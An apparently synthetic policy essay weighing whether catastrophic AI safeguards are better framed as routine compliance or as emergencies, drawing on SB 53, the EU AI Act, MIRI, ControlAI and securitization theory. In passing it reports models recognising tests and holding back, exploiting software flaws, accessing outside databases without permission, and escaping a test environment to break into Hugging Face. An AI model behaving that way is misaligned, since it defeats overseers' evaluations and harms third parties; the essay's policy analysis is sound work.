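# Presenting catastrophic AI safeguards as routine compliance: strategic costs and benefits

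## What it means to present catastrophic-risk safeguards as routine compliance

Catastrophic-risk safeguards aim to stop an AI system from causing or enabling mass casualties, very large damage or a loss of human control. A government or company can present such a safeguard as an urgent response to a threat to survival, or as ordinary compliance work that regular staff carry out on a schedule, like a tax filing or a fire inspection. This choice may affect who accepts the safeguard now and how far anyone can strengthen it later.

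### The companies, the harms and the safeguards

The safeguards apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) counts only a handful of these developers and excludes the many firms that build products on another company's model. The boundary of the frontier depends on the definition used. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best, while SB 53, a California disclosure law, defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

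Discussion of catastrophic AI risk centres on three harms: a model might help an untrained person make a biological or chemical weapon, carry out or assist large cyberattacks, or come to operate outside anyone's control. The evidence for them is uneven. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2025 several developers added protections to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices with such weapons. On loss of control, it found that some experts considered human extinction plausible while others dismissed the whole scenario, and it concluded that the systems of early 2026 lacked the abilities this would require. By November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) described once-hypothetical risks as documented, because models had exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases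 without permission.

None of that was a catastrophe on any definition, though definitions vary widely. Buhl and colleagues use the word for tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The statute text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The word can therefore mean a bad industrial accident or something like a war, which leaves plenty of room in how safeguards are framed.

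The main safeguards are these:

- Testing before release. Staff or hired experts check a model for dangerous abilities, with question sets, simulated tasks and "red-teaming", in which testers play the attacker. Models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a clean result is weaker evidence than it looks.
- Safety frameworks. These are published documents in which a developer explains how it assesses catastrophic risks and what it will do about them. Many contain "if-then commitments": if a model turns out to give novices real help with a weapon, then the company applies specified protections. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025.
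- Incident reports. A developer tells a public authority when something has gone wrong, within a set number of days.
- Outside audits. Independent experts check a company's safety claims against information that the public cannot see. Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of compliance with the frameworks.
- Shutdown capability. This is the practical ability to stop a training run, switch off a model in use or take it off the market. A developer that has published a model's weights, the trained numbers that anyone can then copy and run, has given this up for that model.

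### Words, form and legal strength

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some of its features prominent and suggests what kind of response fits. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, lists four functions of frames: defining a problem, identifying its cause, making a moral judgment and recommending a remedy. Omissions can matter as much as what a frame includes. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The safer programme was chosen by 72 percent of people when it was described as saving 200 lives, but by 22 percent when it was described as resulting in 400 deaths. Frames do not always influence readers, because readers bring their own ideas to a text.

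The emergency frame presents a safeguard as an urgent response to a threat to survival or to society as a whole. Securitization theory, from political science, describes how audiences come to accept such claims. The routine frame presents the safeguard as standard, scheduled compliance work done by regular staff. Climate policy has already moved in the other direction, from "climate risk" to "climate emergency". In *Risk?*, McHugh, Lemos and Morrison reviewed the research on crises to see what this change might do. They noted that risk and crisis both involve uncertainty, but only crisis involves threat and urgency. They found no simple answer to whether the emergency frame helps, since politicians and other actors may treat an emergency as an opportunity or a threat, or deny it. They also described a possible position in which people deny the emergency but recognise the risk, which is close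 to where the routine frame would put AI.

People arguing about "routine" safeguards often confuse how a measure is described with what it is. At least two other properties of a measure can vary while its wording stays the same.

One is institutional form, which covers whether the measure follows a fixed calendar, whether it consists of a checklist, who does the work and who signs. NVIDIA's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, leaves the lowest-risk models to engineering teams, who document their results. A business unit leader must approve models at the fourth of its five risk levels, and an independent committee must approve those at the fifth. These procedures are compliance in form, whatever tone the company takes about the danger. Regular work does not have to follow the calendar alone. Brundage and colleagues want periodic deep reviews for slow-moving matters such as safety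 culture, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring in between.

The other property is legal strength, meaning what a company must do and what happens if it refuses. OpenAI's framework has had a top tier named "Critical", for abilities that could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and the company promised to halt further development there until its safeguards were good enough. This is about as dramatic as corporate prose gets, and it began as a voluntary promise. SB 53 then obliged large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so the same sentence acquired legal force without a change of wording. (A company may still rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.)

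The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, sets out strict powers in dull language. Under the heading "Power to request measures", item (c) of *Article 93*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, allows the European Commission to request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Providers that don't comply face fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Anyone who judges safeguards by their tone will therefore underestimate measures like this one and overestimate weak measures that are presented dramatically.

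Routinization is a separate process, in which a measure becomes regular procedure, whatever people call it. Developers now commonly publish test results in a "model card" at release, even when the tests concern weapons of mass destruction. Outside audits, by contrast, can be described as routine well before they become regular practice. Brundage and colleagues model them on audits of company accounts, which are routine, but the best current practice in AI matches only the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

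### One requirement in two wordings

Suppose a legislature wants developers to test each new model for help with biological weapons before releasing it. Neither of the following texts comes from an actual statute. The first uses the emergency frame:

> A model that helps one person build a pandemic weapon could kill millions. Because of this threat to public survival, no developer shall release a frontier model until it has tested whether the model gives a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon and has blocked any such help.

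The second is an item in an annual audit:

> **Item 14, biological capability.** Before releasing any frontier model during the reporting year, the developer shall have tested whether the model gives a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon and blocked any such help. The auditor shall inspect the dated test record and note exceptions.

Both texts impose the same duty, and a legislature could attach the same penalty to each. The second adds a record and a person who checks it. These are changes of form rather than wording, but they are hard to leave out because an audit item without an auditor would be odd. The comparison would be spoiled if the drafter also replaced the release date with the annual date, so that a company tested once a year regardless of what it released in between. The measure would then be weaker because of the new schedule, not the framing.

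A legislator who votes for the first text more or less has to take a view on whether AI could kill millions. Colleagues who doubt it have a reason to vote no, and experts will not settle the question in time. A legislator who thinks the danger is remote but sees no harm in good records can still vote for the second text. Opponents, who may include companies, can still object to the cost and intrusion of routine requirements such as audits, and in California they did. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators dropped independent audits, which were due to start in 2030, from SB 53 to meet opposition.

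The engineer who runs the test would notice the difference most when the result is unclear. Under the emergency wording, an odd result is a possible disaster, and the engineer would naturally take it to whoever can stop the launch. Under item 14, the test has an owner, a template and a due date, so it probably happens even in a bad week, but an odd result goes into the space for exceptions. If the engineer notices a danger that no item covers, such as a model that seems to recognise the test and hold back, there may be no space for it. Buhl and colleagues contrast checklists with "safety cases", in which the developer has to argue from evidence that a system is safe enough. An audit item could require that kind of argument instead of a tick, though item 14 as written does not.

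A member of the public would hear about the first text on the news and might be alarmed, or might think politicians were exaggerating. The second would hardly make the news, but people would later hear that the company had passed its audit, which could reassure them more than the test justifies. The second text also leaves out the millions of possible deaths, which are the plainest reason to care whether item 14 is done well.

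These are guesses about how people would react, if reasonable ones.

### Three routes to stronger measures

Escalation means moving from existing measures to stronger ones, such as binding standards, shutdown orders or a halt to development. A regulator can do this least conspicuously by tightening routine rules, whether by lowering a threshold, shortening a deadline or demanding better evidence. The levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would suit this well, because a company can move up a level without anyone declaring a crisis. They recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and they consider the top two not yet feasible.

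A regulator can also use a reserve power, a strong power written into a routine regime for exceptional use, such as Article 93 of the EU AI Act. Christoph describes the EU's powers as a sequence. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can demand documents, then evaluate the model itself, and then call for measures, the most severe being withdrawal and recall. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that three weeks later the Office sent companies its first formal requests, headed "Simple request for information". On 11 September, after incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told journalists that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned recall. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern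 mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered this remark new for Brussels. Within 18 days, the Commission had presented its powers under the same statute first as routine and then as dramatic. By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

Under Article 93, if a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may also make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This might remove a danger quickly, but it might also mean that a risk serious enough to justify a recall is handled as routine compliance.

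The remaining route is new law after a shock. Safety cases spread partly this way. Buhl and colleagues trace them to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, which led people to doubt that obeying design rules made a plant or a vehicle safe. But a shock need not lead to a new law if regulators already have suitable powers. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had gone beyond their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. His complaint was partly about paperwork, since a regulator that does not receive incident reports may not learn that there is anything to escalate.

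### The claims that need testing

Supporters of the routine frame can claim that it raises adoption, and that it makes compliance last after the scare has faded and the people who cared most have changed jobs. A fair test of the first claim compares measures of equal legal strength, since a bill that passes after its sponsors have taken out the audits may have passed because of that change and not because of its tone. Filings are poor evidence for the second claim, because an organisation can keep its paperwork in order while its practice drifts away from it, a gap known as decoupling.

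Critics answer that presenting safeguards as routine compliance lowers urgency. This does little harm if voters worry less because a safeguard works, but it defeats most of the safeguard's purpose if engineers stop looking for dangers outside the checklist.

The two sides disagree about whether routine compliance makes escalation easier or harder. It may hinder escalation, because people who have come to see a danger as ordinary business no longer see a need for drastic action. Or it may help, because it leaves trained staff, records and legal powers in place for when they are needed. Both sides could be right about different kinds of escalation. For example, years of annual audits might make it easy to tighten the rules further but almost unthinkable to order a shutdown.

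## The arguments for and against the routine frame

Most people who argue for ordinary AI regulation think that AI, or the work of keeping it safe, is fairly ordinary. They are not trying to get strong measures past reluctant voters by making the measures sound dull. Their opponents think AI may kill everyone, and that governments will not act strongly enough until they grasp this. The dispute about framing is therefore partly about how dangerous AI is, which evidence about persuasion cannot settle.

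### The case for ordinary regulation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for the routine frame in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean similar to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades and through human institutions. They expect the same of AI and think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. If so, that wish would help explain why people easily accept the routine frame, but it wouldn't be a good reason to trust it.

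Their policy argument doesn't depend entirely on the forecast. Experts disagree about catastrophic risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will resolve this, because there are no similar past events from which to calculate the odds. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. It should prefer policies that people with very different beliefs can accept, and that stay useful even if the beliefs behind them turn out to be wrong. Their examples of such "no regret" policies include transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

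Narayanan and Kapoor point to the fight over California's 2024 AI safety bill, which brought sceptics of catastrophic risk together. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests. Others were scholars and advocates for progress, and in Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of these thought the government was overstepping its authority for reasons that could convince only people who already accepted the bill's "unstated premises". This is the recollection of two people on one side of the debate, but it suggests that if only the risk of catastrophe could justify a restriction, calling it compliance may not do much to win over sceptics. These opponents recognised the bill's premises even though they were unstated.

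Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, reaches a similar position from safety engineering, accepting extinction risk as a legitimate research topic but objecting to letting it dominate policy. Lawmakers can write rules against observable failures without first taking a view on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Security engineers and other specialists are also more likely to join a coalition that values their expertise. Kasirzadeh expects less "compliance theatre" too, because companies would work to measurable standards instead of making vague pledges about doomsday. This last claim seems the most doubtful, since a company can meet a standard that measures the wrong thing.

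Kasirzadeh and a colleague reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce a risk. Regulators can therefore draw on plenty of ordinary engineering work. But the count is weak evidence about the size of the extinction risk, because researchers tend to publish on problems they can test.

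One objection is that fixes for today's systems may not work on much more capable ones. Kasirzadeh replies that safety engineering has always advanced in small steps, and that early aircraft inspections grew into today's strict airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures. Aviation is a good example of dull rules becoming strict, but the industry survived each crash and had decades to learn. The comparison fails if the first serious loss of control over an AI system is unrecoverable, or if the technology changes much faster than the rules.

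Other supporters of ordinary institutions reject the idea of a single decisive moment. Casper's *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* calls safety a "neverending, unsexy struggle". His example is nuclear technology, where engineers have largely succeeded in making reactors and warheads do what their users want, but the danger of nuclear war remains. He expects powerful AI to spread to reckless and malicious developers, so he thinks better methods for making AI obey its operators would not be enough. He would focus on government capacity, transparency and preparation for disasters.

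One commenter on Casper's essay replied that the crucial period would last a few decades at most, because systems smarter than people would then transform the institutions too. Another thought Casper's attitude was probably right if survival depended on a long pause in some kinds of AI research. The second comment matters for people who want drastic action, because a pause lasting many years would need inspectors, budgets and records every year, and so would become routine if it succeeded.

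Ordinary paperwork may also have more legal force than it appears to. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) explains that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, which can demand more than an industry usually does. In a 1932 case, the owner of a tugboat without a working radio receiver breached its duty of care, although tugboats commonly lacked one, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost. A court could similarly hold an AI developer to a voluntary standard, such as the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST.

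This gives companies a reason to take routine standards seriously before any new law passes. But it works mainly through the fear of having to pay, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company owns. Good records can also reduce a company's liability, so its lawyers may want extensive documentation even if its engineers learn nothing from it. Kierans and colleagues warn about this themselves, and want the records to show real engagement with new risks.

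In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor published a second Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, in response to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had suggested that AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" regulation. They call a measure more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens companies for what others do with their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue that because other developers can match the best models within months, a government that tried to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would need ever wider powers. They therefore largely fear escalation, which many critics of the routine frame want. By their first test, the break-in at Hugging Face two months later made some restrictions less extraordinary, since part of the harm had now happened.

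Kapoor and Narayanan's most damaging admission is that the US government is bad at ordinary policymaking, after decades of accumulating veto points and procedure. People who consider AI a normal technology and people who don't both support transparency and auditing, yet as of May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action on either. A measure that both sides can accept may still have nobody pushing hard enough to get it passed.

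### The case for talking about extinction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out the opposite approach in its May 2024 communications strategy. It wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, because it believes that smarter-than-human systems will otherwise destroy humanity. MIRI fears that most laws meant to keep humanity alive will be "ground down into ineffective compromises". It thinks lawmakers will pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understand that their own children are in danger.

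Several people advised MIRI to be more diplomatic. It refused, partly because many other groups already do that, and some of their staff privately agree with MIRI while giving the public a weaker message. It also thinks audiences can tell when they are being manipulated, and that only the full message can motivate a demand as large as a worldwide shutdown. MIRI presents this as its best judgment and admits that it has trouble measuring the effect of its interviews and articles. Its point about large demands is still persuasive, because a legislator who has heard only that AI testing resembles a fire inspection has no reason to vote for a shutdown. Advocates who would be satisfied with good testing don't face this problem.

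Whether the routine frame is honest also depends on who uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor can use it sincerely, because they think AI is a normal technology. If MIRI's staff used it, they would be hiding their main reason for wanting the safeguard.

Even MIRI has a "less dramatic request". It asks governments and companies to install an "off-switch", meaning working procedures and controls on computing power that would let them halt dangerous AI development in the future. Keeping this reserve power ready would be dull work, since officials would have to know where the large data centres are and check that the procedures still function.

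Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that the threat of extinction could in principle unite all governments behind a ban, because no state gains if anyone builds a technology that nobody can control. Kasirzadeh, by contrast, expects a broad coalition to form when extinction is in the background. Both may be right, because Kasirzadeh has engineers and sceptical lawmakers in mind, while Browne is writing about rival states. But Browne's argument can only persuade governments that believe in the danger.

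The best evidence that talk of extinction need not put politicians off comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes giving 140 introductory briefings in Britain between September 2024 and February 2026, mostly to members of the Commons, the Lords and the devolved legislatures in person. The lawmakers were asked to support a public statement whose first sentence reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads want the world to give priority to "the risk of extinction from AI". Staffers and MPs who saw the statement beforehand predicted that nobody would sign.

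By February 2026 more than 100 lawmakers had signed ControlAI's statement. The first ten were the hardest to win, and after 40 or 50 the supporters began introducing their colleagues. Supporters include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, according to ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*. The count had reached 125 by 5 May, when *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, assessed the campaign. It compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and found it among the fastest. The climate campaign Zero Hour, for example, gained about 45 parliamentarians a year. About 48.5 percent of the lawmakers who had not supported ControlAI's statement before a meeting went on to sign it. Both writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, which they declare as a possible conflict of interest.

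None of those campaigns gave lawmakers a different message about AI, so there is no comparison group to show whether a briefing about audits and incident reports would have won more or fewer signatures. Lawmakers who accept a meeting may also be unusually open to the subject. García Martínez names other influences, including the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development. The campaign disproves the prediction that nobody would sign, but it doesn't show that talk of extinction works better than a calmer message. Experiments that vary the wording can test that more directly.

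The statement also pairs an alarming diagnosis with an ordinary request. It asks the government to keep its promise to introduce "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A lawmaker can support that without wanting anything like a shutdown.

ControlAI later went further and drafted a bill to ban the development and use of superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to back it. The government declined. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* (Pinsent Masons) notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was also calling for a new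 AI oversight body with real powers, so the pressure for regulation did not come only from people worried about extinction.

Sobel had tried a less conspicuous route in March. According to lgonza, he and a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The amendment would put this emergency power in a fairly ordinary bill, although its supporters included people who had signed the extinction statement. By May, the Commons had not yet considered it.

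### Whether a weak first law leads to a stronger one

Supporters of an early, modest law can draw on research into policy sequencing. *Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) uses Germany and California to show how early climate policies can remove obstacles to stricter ones. Support for renewable energy, for instance, can lower its cost and create an industry that wants more climate policy. A modest AI law might work in a similar way. A reporting requirement gives an agency a reason to hire people who can interpret test results, and over time supplies them with data. An audit requirement creates audit firms, which have an interest in more audits. Developers that have already paid for compliance may want the same rules to bind their rivals.

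A weak AI law can also make a stronger one harder to pass. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that major change becomes possible when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics come together. He called this a policy window, and it is usually brief. It can close when those involved feel they have dealt with the problem, and a weak AI law could produce that feeling. Politicians could say they had acted, companies could ask for time to let the new rules work, and campaigners would struggle to revive interest in the subject. Psychologists have found a related effect in an experiment where a weak measure reduced support for a strong one.

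Disasters can create opportunities to change policy. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied what he called focusing events, which are sudden, fairly rare and harmful, and which the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. Such an event draws attention, but a new law depends a good deal on organised groups being ready to use it. An existing agency with good records could quickly make a strong proposal. Having such an agency could also give politicians an excuse to demand better enforcement instead of changing the law.

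AI incidents do not fit Birkland's description neatly, because policymakers may have to rely on the company to disclose them, as the EU did with the Hugging Face break-in. People who expect a crisis to bring stronger laws therefore also have a reason to want a routine reporting rule.

Recent events in the United States are some evidence against the idea that weak laws use up the demand for stronger measures. California's SB 53 became law without requiring independent audits, but by 4 December 2026 a White House task force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Members of Congress had also proposed three serious bills, each of which would create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models, though none had passed. California's law may not have helped to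 create the demand for these measures, because the year's incidents gave federal policymakers their own reasons to act.

### A simple model of the choice

A small calculation shows how these arguments fit together. It is purely illustrative, and all its inputs are invented. Let V be the share of catastrophic risk that a strategy removes on average:

V = a[(1 − e)s + eS] + (1 − a)e0·S

The first part covers the case where a legislature adopts the safeguard, which happens with probability a. The safeguard then either stays as it is and removes a share s of the risk, or escalates, with probability e, to a stronger version that removes a larger share, S. The second part covers the case where the safeguard fails at first. The stronger version may still pass later, with probability e0, perhaps because the failed attempt made people take the danger seriously.

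| | Routine | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of adoption (a) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Risk removed by the first version (s) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Risk removed by the stronger version (S) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance of escalation after adoption (e) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chance of escalation after early failure (e0) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Average risk removed (V)** | **0.236** | **0.234** |

In the routine case, an adopted law removes 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28 of the risk on average. The chance of adoption is 0.8, so the first attempt has an expected benefit of 0.224, and the chance of succeeding later if it fails adds 0.012. In the emergency case, the first attempt contributes 0.150 and later success 0.084, so more than a third of the benefit comes from attempts that fail at first. By this reasoning, MIRI could accept losing early votes.

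The two strategies are almost equal, but a modest change in e, the chance of escalation after a routine law, separates them. If e is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the routine result falls to 0.204. If it is 0.4, the result rises to 0.300. With the other numbers fixed, the routine strategy does better whenever e is above about 0.19. Someone who believes in policy sequencing will choose a high e, and someone who thinks weak laws make stronger ones less likely will choose a low one.

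The emergency result is less sensitive to its own e but depends heavily on adoption. Increasing the chance of adoption from 0.3 to 0.4 would raise the result to 0.272. ControlAI's signatures are relevant to that chance, though signing a statement is much easier than passing a law.

The example also assumes that the emergency frame produces a stronger first law. If both first laws removed only 0.2 of the risk and the other original numbers stayed the same, the emergency result would drop to 0.204 and the routine strategy would do better. The routine frame therefore compares more favorably than the table suggests when the frames differ only in wording and the laws are equally strong.

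Some critics go further and say that a weak law is worse than none. But a routine law that ruled out any later escalation (e = 0) would still remove 0.2 of the risk. Failing to pass it would be better only if failure led to the strong version more than one time in three. That could happen, but expecting it requires a lot of confidence in the next attempt.

The model does not account for timing, which matters most to people who expect danger soon. A stronger law that takes effect after the catastrophe removes none of the risk, so e should count only escalation that comes in time. Someone who expects dangerous systems within three years should use a lower e than someone who expects them in thirty, even if they agree about how politics works.

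## What securitization theory says about emergency and routine

Whether a modest AI law leads to a stronger one depends partly on how governments come to accept drastic measures. Securitization theory, which a group of scholars known as the Copenhagen School developed in the 1990s, is an attempt to explain this. Its standard statement is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. They were more interested in how people come to treat a danger as a matter of survival than in which dangers are real.

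### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Securitization starts with a "securitizing actor", such as a minister, a general or a group of scientists. *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance* (Morsut and Engen, 2023) describes how this actor names something valuable that needs protection, the "referent object". This is often the state, but it can also be a society, an ecosystem or all of humanity. The actor then claims that a particular danger threatens the object's existence and calls for urgent measures outside normal politics. This bid is called a "securitizing move", and securitization succeeds when the relevant audience accepts it. The government can then act in ways that people would otherwise reject, for example in secret or without the usual votes.

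ControlAI's briefings for British lawmakers contain most of the parts that securitization theory describes. The campaigners are the securitizing actor, humanity is the referent object, superintelligence is the threat and the lawmakers are the audience. The exceptional measure is missing, because Parliament could use its ordinary procedures to pass both the regulation and the ban that ControlAI wants.

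In this theory, a measure is "exceptional" if it falls outside the rules that normally bind a government, however severe it is. If the European Commission recalled a model under Article 93 of the AI Act, the company would suffer badly, but the Commission would be following a procedure that legislators had written years earlier. A president who sent soldiers to switch off a data centre without legal authority would be taking an exceptional measure, even if the centre reopened two days later. A reserve power is an attempt to allow severe measures without breaking the rules. People who say that only the emergency frame can produce strong measures usually mean severe ones, so securitization theory, which is mostly about breaking rules, supports them less than they might expect.

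An audience can also accept the danger but reject the measure. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) mentions that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met AI industry leaders in 2023 to discuss existential risks. In 2026, a different British government declined to support the ban on superintelligence.

The theory does not help in deciding whether such an alarm is justified. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, stress that an issue can become securitized without endangering anyone's survival if it is portrayed persuasively enough as a threat. An audience can also remain unconvinced of a real danger.

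Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde saw securitization as a failure to deal with a problem through normal politics, which should ideally run by routine procedures. Wæver argued for "desecuritization", or returning issues to ordinary debate. At the time, other scholars wanted governments to treat poverty, the environment and gender equality as security issues. According to Hobson and Corry, Wæver objected that these scholars had not considered how the language of security, with its division into "us" and "them", would affect the politics of those subjects. That language had developed around national sovereignty and the Cold War. Wæver also warned that states might use it to expand their power without good reason.

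Wæver's warning applies to AI, since a government that declared an emergency might claim power over computing, research and perhaps publication. But someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone can accept those powers and still want the emergency. The warning should worry them more if emergency powers might fail to remove the danger, for instance because officials took over a dangerous project and continued it in secret.

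### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

Many catastrophic-risk safeguards are hard to classify as either emergency or ordinary politics. Testing a model before release breaks no rules, but makers of ordinary software are not asked to check whether their product could start a pandemic. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, proposed a separate category for cases like this, using climate change as the main example. Corry distinguishes threats, which directly cause harm, from risks, which lie in the conditions that make harm possible. Riskification means treating an issue as a lasting risk to be governed by precaution and planning, without emergency powers.

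For example, a person using a model to make a pathogen is a threat, and the police can arrest that person. A model that would help anyone who asked is a condition that makes such threats possible. An arrest does not remove that condition, so the government has to keep managing it for as long as people can use the model.

The table below roughly follows Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's comparison of the three approaches, which they adapted from work on climate policy by Mark Rhinard and colleagues. Its bottom row gives illustrative AI examples.

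| | Threat | Risk | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people describe the issue | A direct danger to the survival of something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | Something people can measure, adjust and manage |
| Aim of the response | Defence | Better governance and resilience | The best balance with other goods |
| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | Precautions, including safety margins | Trade-offs |
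| AI example | Seizing a data centre without legal authority | Testing every new model, even when harm seems unlikely | Dropping a test that costs more than it seems to be worth |

The routine frame is compatible with both riskification and normal politics, and the difference matters to a company that wants to save money. Under riskification, a biological test is a precaution, and the developer has to run it even when nobody expects it to find anything. Under normal politics, the test is an ordinary cost of business, so the developer can ask the regulator to weigh the cost against the benefit, and after several years of clean results the benefit will look small even if the danger hasn't changed. Supporters of the routine frame therefore need a way to keep precaution in the rules after most people have stopped thinking about catastrophe. A legislature could write the reason for the test into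 the statute, though this would bring back some of the alarming language that the routine frame leaves out.

Critics, including the international relations scholar William Clapton, object that risk and exception are not clearly separate. Morsut and Engen use Covid-19 lockdowns and compulsory masks to illustrate riskification, because the authorities explained these measures openly and the public saw them as legitimate. But an order to stay at home is among the most exceptional measures a government can take in peacetime. If riskification can include lockdowns, it doesn't guarantee mild measures, and a government can present a wide range of measures as precautions.

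Corry acknowledges that some writers on risk think the language of risk makes exceptional measures permanent and extends them to hypothetical dangers. Hobson and Corry later raised a similar concern about existential risk. They point to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which concerns technologies so destructive that preventing their misuse might require surveillance of the entire planet. Since someone could always misuse such a technology, the surveillance would have no natural end.

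Strong controls can also grow without anyone declaring a threat. Huysmans (2011) argued in *What's in an act?* that banal-looking practices and devices, which he called "little security nothings", had largely displaced dramatic declarations about security. Airport staff, for example, can routinely use a watch list to turn travellers away without a minister saying anything. An AI developer might begin by checking the identity of customers who ask detailed questions about viruses, later share its records with a government agency, and eventually let the agency block accounts. Each step could be a small addition to a compliance manual, but together they would form a powerful system of control that no parliament had debated.

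Huysmans's argument counts against the view that routine measures must stay weak. It also gives defenders of civil liberties a reason to distrust routine measures, because a government that declares an emergency at least has to do it publicly.

### Climate alarm and technical management

Climate politics is a discouraging precedent for advocates of the emergency frame, who expect alarm to lead to strong action. In *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, Methmann and Rothe (2012) studied how people in global climate politics talked about cutting emissions, adapting to warming and the consequences for security. They found much language about crisis and apocalypse, but it rarely led to exceptional measures. Instead, it led to piecemeal, technocratic work of the kind usually associated with risk management.

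Methmann and Rothe argue that technical management depends on the alarm, because talk of catastrophe gives the everyday work its authority, much as images of the apocalypse gave Christian pastors theirs. They therefore do not think that the alarm simply failed. Methmann later gave the example of the Clean Development Mechanism, a UN scheme that let rich countries meet part of their emissions targets by paying for cuts in poorer ones. It involved project documents, outside auditors and certificates. Methmann concluded that the scheme, which claimed to save the climate, "in fact protects business as usual from climate protection" (quoted in Cassegard 2015).

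AI shows signs of a similar sequence. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In October President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI that required developers of models above a certain size to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that the pharmaceutical and aviation industries have long had similar requirements. Without the alarm, the order might have been weaker or come later, but the sequence alone is not enough to show this.

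The extinction statement only partly fits the emergency frame. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify it as threat-based because it refers to extinction and compares AI with dangers that have led to exceptional measures before. But it does not call for any particular measure, so a signatory could support a shutdown, a research fund or a new reporting form. This helps explain why so many company heads signed, and it left governments free to choose the response.

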